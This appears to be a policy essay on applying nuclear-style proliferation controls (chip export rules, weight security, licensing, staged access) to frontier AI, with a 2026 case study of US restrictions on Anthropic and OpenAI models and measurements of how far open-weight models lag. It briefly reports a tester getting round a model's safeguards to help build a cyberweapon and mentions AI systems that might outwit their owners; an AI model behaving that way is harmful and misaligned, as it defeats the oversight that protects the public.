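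Supplier countries have also relaxed the rules for a country with enough influence. In 2008, after three days of intense American diplomacy, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to conduct nuclear trade with India, which still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group has not given Pakistan, another non-signatory, the same exemption.

The controls have protected incumbents less consistently in commerce. Germany and the Netherlands became major suppliers of uranium enrichment without having nuclear weapons, and South Korea now exports reactors. But the countries that mastered enrichment early kept their plants and have since made the technology much harder for others to buy. A newcomer must either buy fuel from one of the few established sellers or develop enrichment alone and risk suspicion or sanctions.

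## Nuclear-style controls applied to AI chips, model weights and releases

Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs a material that few countries can make. Advocates of proliferation control hope that controlling advanced chips can slow the spread of AI in a similar way. They also want to control who holds a model's weights, when its developer may release it and who uses it first. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and the US government tried several of these controls.

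### Why a few supervised developers might be safer

With fewer developers, inspectors have fewer sites to visit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, predicts that regulators could cope because few models would need review, since dangerous capabilities take a very large investment. Frontier training also needs big data centres. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think satellites could easily spot an undeclared one (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

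With fewer developers, thieves would also have fewer copies to steal. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 14% with three developers and about 40% with ten. These figures assume that thieves would try no harder with only three targets, which is doubtful, but three large companies could also afford better security than ten smaller ones.

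When only one developer has a dangerous capability, it can give defenders a head start by holding back. If five developers reach that capability in the same month, defenders get the head start only if all five hold back.

Finally, a supervisor can stop a release if the weights are still private. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Government inspectors tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, which they could not have done with a file that anyone can copy.

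Having fewer developers would make them easier to inspect and their models easier to protect from theft. Being able to stop a release depends instead on closed models and a supervisor with legal authority, and this would work about as well with twenty closed developers as with three. Part of the argument people make for concentration is therefore an argument against publishing weights.

### Chips in place of enriched uranium

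Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They aim to keep weaponisable AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, but do not expect to deny it to China. They think the United States and China will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. They also think both countries have an interest in keeping chips from terrorists, just as Washington wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium.

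Under their scheme, a company selling high-end chips applies for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record can earn an exemption if they report every resale or move. Officials visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and use cameras that reveal tampering. When a buyer declares chips obsolete, officials verify that nobody can quietly resell them.

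Some of the enforcement could be built into the chips themselves. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals between itself and several known landmarks, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could shut it down in a country where it isn't allowed. A chip might also need regular signed permission to keep running, or connect only to an approved list of other chips so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

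Advocates of nuclear-style controls choose chips because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the compute used to train a model has a more than 95% correlation with its scores on standard tests. A developer that is behind can still catch up with less hardware if it has better methods, as DeepSeek did in 2024.

### Restraint in return for benefits

Denying chips to other countries gives them no reason to cooperate. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) therefore proposes an exchange modelled loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would hold their frontier developers to common safety standards, share the gains from safe AI, and prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk models. They could share the gains through subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. A country that broke the rules could lose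 access to frontier hardware and software.

The threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which a country could import advanced chips only after an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI.

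O'Keefe acknowledges that the comparison with uranium is imperfect, because chips have far more harmless uses, and that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. A country that received chips and weights might also leave the agreement and keep them. Suppliers could avoid this by offering only access to models on their own servers, but recipients would then depend on foreign suppliers that could cut them off, as countries without enrichment plants depend on foreign fuel.

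### What the United States has done with chips

American policy has been less consistent than either proposal. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have regulated sales of the most powerful chips, and the storage of advanced weights, in every country. It divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025): close allies, which would have faced almost no restrictions; countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which American rules already barred from buying the chips; and a large group in between. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

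The Commerce Department can also act without a general rule. It has blocked sales of advanced chips to China by sending companies "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who access controlled technology remotely.

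Meanwhile the government has been promoting exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the government to use its exports programme as a tool of economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. O'Keefe's exchange would require more of buyers, because a country's access to chips would depend on how it regulated its own developers.

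Chip controls exclude developers in embargoed countries and newcomers elsewhere that cannot get a licence and have to rent capacity from a company that has one. They strengthen American cloud providers and the frontier developers those providers supply. They are less clearly good for Nvidia, which loses customers. Chinese chip makers face weaker foreign competition at home, and O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry.

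Nobody has measured how long chip controls have delayed anyone. The best available figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the gap roughly shows how far behind Chinese developers are, but they might have been behind even with all the chips they wanted. The gap narrowed while controls were in force, which is evidence against the idea that the controls were steadily widening America's lead, at least in hacking.

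### Guarding the weights

A company that has trained a dangerous model must stop others from copying it. Hendrycks and colleagues would have developers limit access to the few employees who need it, run programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and undergo government-mandated break-in tests. The government would help vet staff and share what it knows about foreign hackers.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to keep model weights from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who would leak them on principle. They consider it implausible to secure the weights against a superpower. Chinese nationals, they write, make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Removing these researchers would send skilled people abroad, and the remaining staff would have to work at an isolated site. A rival government might still get a copy, and the policy relies on that government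 to guard it too.

Securing model weights against theft also stops customers from running the best models on their own machines, as a hospital might want to do to keep patient records in-house. These customers have to rent access, which strengthens the developer and any cloud provider secure enough to host the model. A law requiring the same protection from every developer hurts small ones, because much of the cost is the same however many customers a company has.

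There is no good public evidence of how long securing model weights has delayed proliferation. A thief who copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened.

### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* bases its five-step licensing scheme on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The steps begin before the AI model exists.

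1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of compute applies to a regulator.
2. The developer describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects along the way. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and authorises training.
3. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
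4. The developer carries out the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

Starting controls before training matters because a developer can misuse a model, lose control of it or have it stolen without selling it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside the company among the main difficulties of enforcement.

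American commercial aviation has an encouraging safety record, with only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. But aviation regulators know a great deal about how aircraft fail, which limits the comparison with AI. *Certified Safe* concedes that AI regulators would need a comprehensive list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them, and that such evaluations urgently need improving. A certificate based on poor tests could make a dangerous model look safe.

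Hendrycks and colleagues, who support most of the other controls, are wary of licensing for a similar reason. Good practice in AI changes every year, and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage if someone uses their model to cause great harm, for example by building a weapon of mass destruction. This would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for instructions.

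Requiring approval for releases excludes developers that cannot afford to apply or to wait for a decision. A six-month wait for every model does not by itself lengthen the leader's advantage, because a follower that was six months behind remains six months behind. The leader gains if reviews take longer for inexperienced applicants, if some followers give up, or if it can use its own model for research while it waits. A newcomer also has no approved model to sell during the review, while established companies keep earning money from their older ones.

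### A line for open weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. A developer would test its model before publication and keep the weights private if the model reached that level. The developer could still sell access with safeguards, and give scientists who needed the restricted abilities access to them after verifying their identity.

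In the United States, such a limit would face legal obstacles. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls on such models can work only at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts might also treat weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether they will, and recommends building constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system in case they do.

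An American limit would also do little by itself, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that China might soon change its rules as models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Four months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI still published the weights of the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

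A limit on open weights probably reduces competition more than any of the other controls. It excludes start-ups that build on free models, organisations that need to keep their data in-house and many safety researchers. Closed developers benefit because they no longer compete with a free substitute. Even a ban based only on virology skills could keep a model that is valuable for medicine or programming out of circulation, because the strongest models are good at many things.

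### Choosing the first users

Staged access is a compromise between keeping a model secret and selling it to everyone. The developer first gives access to the users who can do the most good with the model, then to more users as safeguards improve or the danger declines. The developer checks who its customers are and can cut off those who misuse the model.

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos Preview model in stages through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 selected organisations. This first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In October, it replaced direct invitations with three access tiers that qualifying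 security professionals could apply for.

This is a sensible way to choose, but it left out almost everyone. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access by June. The choice also had commercial effects. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and only one bank, JPMorganChase. Their competitors had to wait or use a weaker model while Anthropic decided who would get access next.

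The value of holding Mythos Preview back depends on what attackers could use instead, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already public. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the April version was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Many early benchmarks did not show this gap because scores were already close to the maximum. Anthropic therefore withheld a real advantage, though attackers already had a strong model.

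### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump had promised to remove restrictions on AI, but Mythos Preview prompted his administration to seek earlier access to models like it. On 2 June he signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which instructed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else, then work with officials to choose the first outside users.

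The order covers less than *Certified Safe* proposes. Its test concerns hacking, not biology or loss of control. The 30-day period comes before release, so a developer can train the model and use it internally without permission. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and that one concern was that a voluntary review could become licensing. The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

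### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter requiring an export licence for foreigners to use Mythos 5 and the three-day-old Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

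The legal basis was uncertain too. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That could cover weights, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein thinks the government could argue that some of the model's dangerous answers are controlled technology, but a ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Harvard Law Review points out that the Diffusion Rule would have created a specific control category for weights. The Trump administration had already rescinded that rule.

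The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It then lifted all the controls, and customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The episode showed that a government can stop a closed model within hours. Anthropic's customers needed another supplier for almost three weeks, which gave its competitors a chance to win their business. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

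### Is it licensing?

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

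Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to treat a request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes an involuntary preapproval system.

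They are right about the effect on these two companies. But the arrangement lacks most of what *Certified Safe* calls for in a system of approval. No statute requires approval, and developers have no published standard to meet. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Two cases within a month are also weak evidence of a lasting system, and the secrecy makes it hard to know how officials have treated later models.

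Secret tests can harm competition as well as fairness, because a newcomer cannot prepare for them as it could for a demanding public test, or be sure that officials will apply them equally. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. That fear is plausible, since the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court for months before the June letter. RANE also warns that limits on American models could shift overseas sales to Chinese competitors.

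### How long access was delayed

The restrictions of 2026 can at least be dated.

| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld, until the public received Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5 switched off | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners, until officials cleared it | 26 June to 8 July | 12 days |
| Mythos 5 available only as a closed model, until an open-weight model matched it at hacking | June to November | About 5 months |

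Anthropic kept the hacking ability from the public for longer than the nine weeks, because Fable 5 passed requests about hacking to a weaker model. The last row is a better guide. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

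So keeping Mythos 5 closed delayed unrestricted access to that level of skill by about five months, compared with publishing its weights in June. That access came a little sooner than Anthropic expected on 2 June, when it forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The government's two interventions added days or weeks and did not affect Moonshot.

Five months can be valuable if defenders use them. In late October, people began to speak of "Black October" after a flood of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. Disclosing a flaw lets defenders fix it, but also shows attackers where to look until it is fixed. Anthropic had found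 in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than discovering them. Holding back a model for longer would therefore help mainly if software maintainers could complete more repairs in the extra time.

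## Where the comparison with nuclear technology holds and where it fails

Researchers have looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI for at least a decade. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Hatz excluded works on extending existing treaties to military uses of AI.

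The 43 works cover four problem areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Most of the researchers say that AI differs from nuclear technology, and Hatz finds that they use the comparison in ways that do not depend on close similarity. They draw concepts from nuclear history, such as mutual deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for AI projects. They also draw warnings from it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Researchers can also propose an international monopoly on computing power without seeming naive, because governments seriously discussed one on atomic energy in 1946.

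Hatz's selection criteria probably excluded works by people who think nuclear history is irrelevant to AI, so the 43 works in the review show how people use the comparison but not how often it misleads them. A concept or a warning is also not enough to base a policy on, because whether a nuclear control would work for AI depends on how far AI shares the properties that made the control work for uranium.

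### Chips, copies and inspectors

Chips are the closest match to uranium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects most of the analogy but accepts that bombs and large models both need a finite physical input. It estimates that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But physics sets the minimum amount of uranium in a bomb, whereas better methods keep reducing the compute that a given level of AI requires. Chip controls can therefore hold back developers who want the newest capabilities, but they become less effective every year at preventing people from getting a particular capability, such as expert help with a pathogen.

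Nuclear inspectors protect material by measuring it. If a plant's records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the store holds 95, they know something is wrong. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not detect the theft, and the thief can make as many more copies as they like. Material accounting and recovery therefore have no useful equivalent for weights. Secure storage, tests before release and selling access instead of weights can still work, because they come before anyone has a copy.

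In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, which revealed the Soviet Union's secret bomb test. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nothing similar would probably reveal a rival's first superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses people in every field of thought. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to draft office emails. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if countries concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Inspectors could then check a limit on chips by visiting declared sites, whereas a limit on what models can do would need evaluators inside the companies.

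### Civil uses and private owners

Civil and military nuclear work are less separate than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and reprocessing has civil uses. Still, a country can have nuclear electricity without enriching or reprocessing anything itself. The nearest equivalent in AI is buying access to a closed model. But nobody can build a bomb from a reactor's electricity, whereas a model's answer about a toxin could help a poisoner as well as a chemist. Supplying a service instead of the underlying technology is still useful, but an AI supplier has to filter what it sells. Banning the dangerous stage of production would sacrifice far more benefits in AI than it did in the nuclear industry, because training produces a model's useful abilities together with its dangerous ones.

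Ownership also differs. The American government built the first enrichment plants and later decided what companies could own. In AI, companies came first. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. A state monopoly would now require governments to take over existing businesses. Licensing would not, and neither would rules modelled on nuclear liability law, which commonly makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents, requires insurance and limits total liability. Copying that limit would have a drawback, because AI developers would not bear the full cost of the catastrophes that advocates of control want them to prevent.

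After Hiroshima, the destructive power of the atomic bomb was clear. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and governments disagree about how likely one is. But the Baruch Plan failed even though governments agreed about the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Governments could still agree on narrow rules against harms they already recognise, such as the use of AI to help make biological weapons. A broad treaty that depends on a shared estimate of existential risk is much less likely.

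### Accidents and defences

An arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a few recognised holders of the technology, could reduce misuse of AI but would do little about loss of control over it. As the Modern War Institute essay points out, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas an AI system might outwit its owners.

Nuclear power regulation is a better model here, because reactor accidents can happen to well-meaning operators. Hatz describes proposals to borrow its principle of "affirmative safety", under which the developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit. Rivals also have reason to share safety techniques. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Hatz summarises research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that such cooperation becomes harder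 with more complex technology, because explaining how a safeguard works can expose secrets.

Governments have never had a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so they have relied on the threat of retaliation. That threat does little to deter an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model. But developers can repair software, and the same attack then fails no matter who has the model. A control that only delays the spread of a capability can therefore be more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, provided people use the time to build defences.

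### How far behind the followers are

The length of that delay depends on how soon others match a frontier model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this by finding the day on which a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI instead combines many tests into one index, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares hacking ability.

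| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
| General ability, American open-weight models only (Raschka) | 3 December | 177 days |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | January to May | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October | 6–7 months |

The lag Raschka measures was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. These figures compare only public releases, and Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

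The choice of test also matters. In late October the company Artificial Analysis added harder and less public tests to its main ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), 祁 (2026) suspects that the old tests had hidden a real gap, and that AI's growing role in improving AI may now be widening it.

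The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

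### Short rents and short containment

If rivals catch up within months, monopoly rents and containment are both short-lived, and the remedies each side favours become much less effective. A competition authority that took two years to break up a leading developer would finish long after other companies had matched the model that prompted the complaint. A government that licensed only three developers would contain a capability only until someone outside its jurisdiction reproduced it.

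*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if open models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, models could become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. The newsletter Interconnects treats this outcome as less certain, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In that case, a leading laboratory could earn high profits for years from a series of new abilities, even if each gave it only a brief advantage.

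The leading AI developer may always have some dangerous ability that nobody else has, but the abilities it had a year earlier will be free to download and will remain so. A new lead therefore does not restore containment, which makes fast following a bigger problem for advocates of control than for people worried about rents. A policy that slows followers would prolong containment, but it would also prolong high prices.

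### Learning from a rival's answers

AI developers behind the leaders keep up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Nuclear policy never faced this problem, because buying electricity from a nuclear plant does not teach the buyer how to enrich uranium.

The evidence on how much distillation helps followers is patchy. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho thinks distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a threefold saving would give it the equivalent of about a third.

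How well a model learns from a stronger model's answers depends a lot on its size. Developers trained several smaller models on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, which scores 80% on a mathematics competition. The largest scored 73% on the same competition, and the smallest, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 29%. Models trained this way may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. Their developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

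Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found evidence of increasingly sophisticated methods for training Chinese rivals on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, which their developers have published for others to use.

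How much Chinese developers depend on American models affects the case for coordinated pacing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. In that case, Chinese developers could still advance using their own chips, researchers and data, but whatever they get from American models would improve more slowly. Today's lag doesn't measure how much each source contributes.

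Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a follower needs only the model's answers. A developer can check its customers, look for suspicious bulk use, or sell its best model only to selected organisations. Restricting sales would probably slow followers most, but it would also deny the model to honest customers, including companies that want to compete with the developer in other markets.

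### What a few months bought in 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. In July, open models had not yet repeated the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether they would. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so defenders had roughly seven months to prepare after Mythos Preview was announced.

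They found thousands of serious flaws in that time, but a fix protects nobody until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. It could do so after Firefox's developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Getting updates to users sooner would have helped, but holding back a newer closed model would not have, since GLM-5.3 was already public.

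Repairs had also fallen behind discoveries, so adding repair capacity can help as much as allowing more time. Suppose maintainers have a backlog of 5,000 serious flaws and can fix 500 a month. A five-month delay lets them fix half. If they could fix 1,000 a month, they would clear the backlog in the same five months, and no developer would need a longer monopoly.

Some defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, because a skilled security team gains from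 having a strong model early, while a hospital gains from delay if its suppliers repair their software in time.

Evidence from 2026 supports a limited case for delay in cybersecurity. Most of it concerns flaws that defenders found, which are easier to count than attacks that never happened. Delay is less promising in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

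### Other industries as models

Klyman and Piliero suggest learning from aviation, finance, medicines, biosecurity, cyberspace and outer space. Makrehchi thinks the nuclear comparison captures AI's worst risks, but also draws comparisons with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and the history of computing. These comparisons support very different ways of organising the AI industry.

| Comparison | Main form of control | Industry it favours |
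|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Regulators certify each type of aircraft | A few manufacturers and many airlines |
| Electricity | Regulators set prices and require equal access | A few producers or network owners and very wide use |
| Medicines | Regulators approve each product, and patents expire | Inventors with temporary monopolies, then many makers of copies |
| Biosecurity | Rules become stricter as the work becomes more dangerous | Many laboratories, of which a few may do the most dangerous work |
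| Outer space | Governments limit conduct and answer for their companies | Any number of companies |

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, partly because designing one is very expensive and certification adds to what a newcomer must spend. The many airlines that buy from them still compete for passengers. An AI industry organised this way could have low prices for finished services and high prices for the models behind them.

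The comparison with electricity makes the drawbacks of restriction easier to see. Makrehchi expects a few producers and wide use, and recommends open standards, competition policy and treating computing power as public infrastructure. The Modern War Institute essay cites Ding's finding that countries often gain more from spreading such a technology throughout their economies than from inventing it. On this view, keeping a good model from most businesses for years would waste much of its value. But electricity does not help an ordinary customer plan an epidemic, as an AI model might, so rules designed for electricity would not address misuse.

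Rules on conduct, like those for outer space, can be set without deciding how many developers there should be. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, which American officials later accused China of breaking. Such rules might restrain governments and the companies they answer for, but they offer little protection against a criminal who has downloaded a model.

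Biosecurity is the closest match on copying and accidents, because a pathogen can reproduce and can escape from a careful laboratory. Klyman and Piliero propose risk assessments like those for dangerous pathogen research, tiers for laboratories, and separate agencies to authorise them and shut them down. These rules would restrict dangerous work rather than the number of companies, so most small developers could carry on as before. Enforcement is a weakness, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection agency and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. A biologist also usually knows which pathogen an experiment will use, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only during or after training. A tiered system for AI would therefore have to test models as they develop, and move a dangerous one into a stricter tier before anyone could copy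 it.

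## The case for open competition as a safety policy

Tiers, licences and staged access rest on the assumption that a dangerous model is safest when few people have it. Some researchers, and many companies that sell or use open-weight models, think that spreading AI widely is safer as well as cheaper. They argue that outsiders can examine an open model, that societies can strengthen their defences more reliably than they can deny access, that many different models will not all fail together, and that nobody should have sole control of the strongest AI. Only some of these arguments depend on publishing model weights.

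### Examining a model from the inside

A customer who uses a model through its developer's interface sends and receives text. A researcher with the weights can record the numbers that pass through the network as it produces each word, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour such as lying, and alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. They can also train the model further to learn how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model behind its interface. AISI lists this stability as a benefit of open weights, and its Model Transparency team needs weights for some of its safety research.

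Researchers need the weights for this work, but developers don't have to release them publicly. A developer could give vetted researchers internal access, as Amodei proposes for evaluators. They could then study the newest model instead of one that is months behind, and see training data and internal records, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. This arrangement is better than open release for judging whether a particular frontier model is dangerous.

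But there are few evaluators of this kind, and they need permission from the company whose product they judge. A graduate student with an unpopular idea can start work on an open model without permission. Much of what the student learns should carry over to closed models built in similar ways, and a model six months behind the frontier is usually good enough for this work. Outside scrutiny is therefore a good reason to keep capable open models available, but it only weakly supports publishing the weights of every frontier model.

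### Building defences instead of denying access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that policy should rely mainly on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They return to the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that controls on access depend on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Defences spread across software companies, hospitals and laboratories do not all fail at once.

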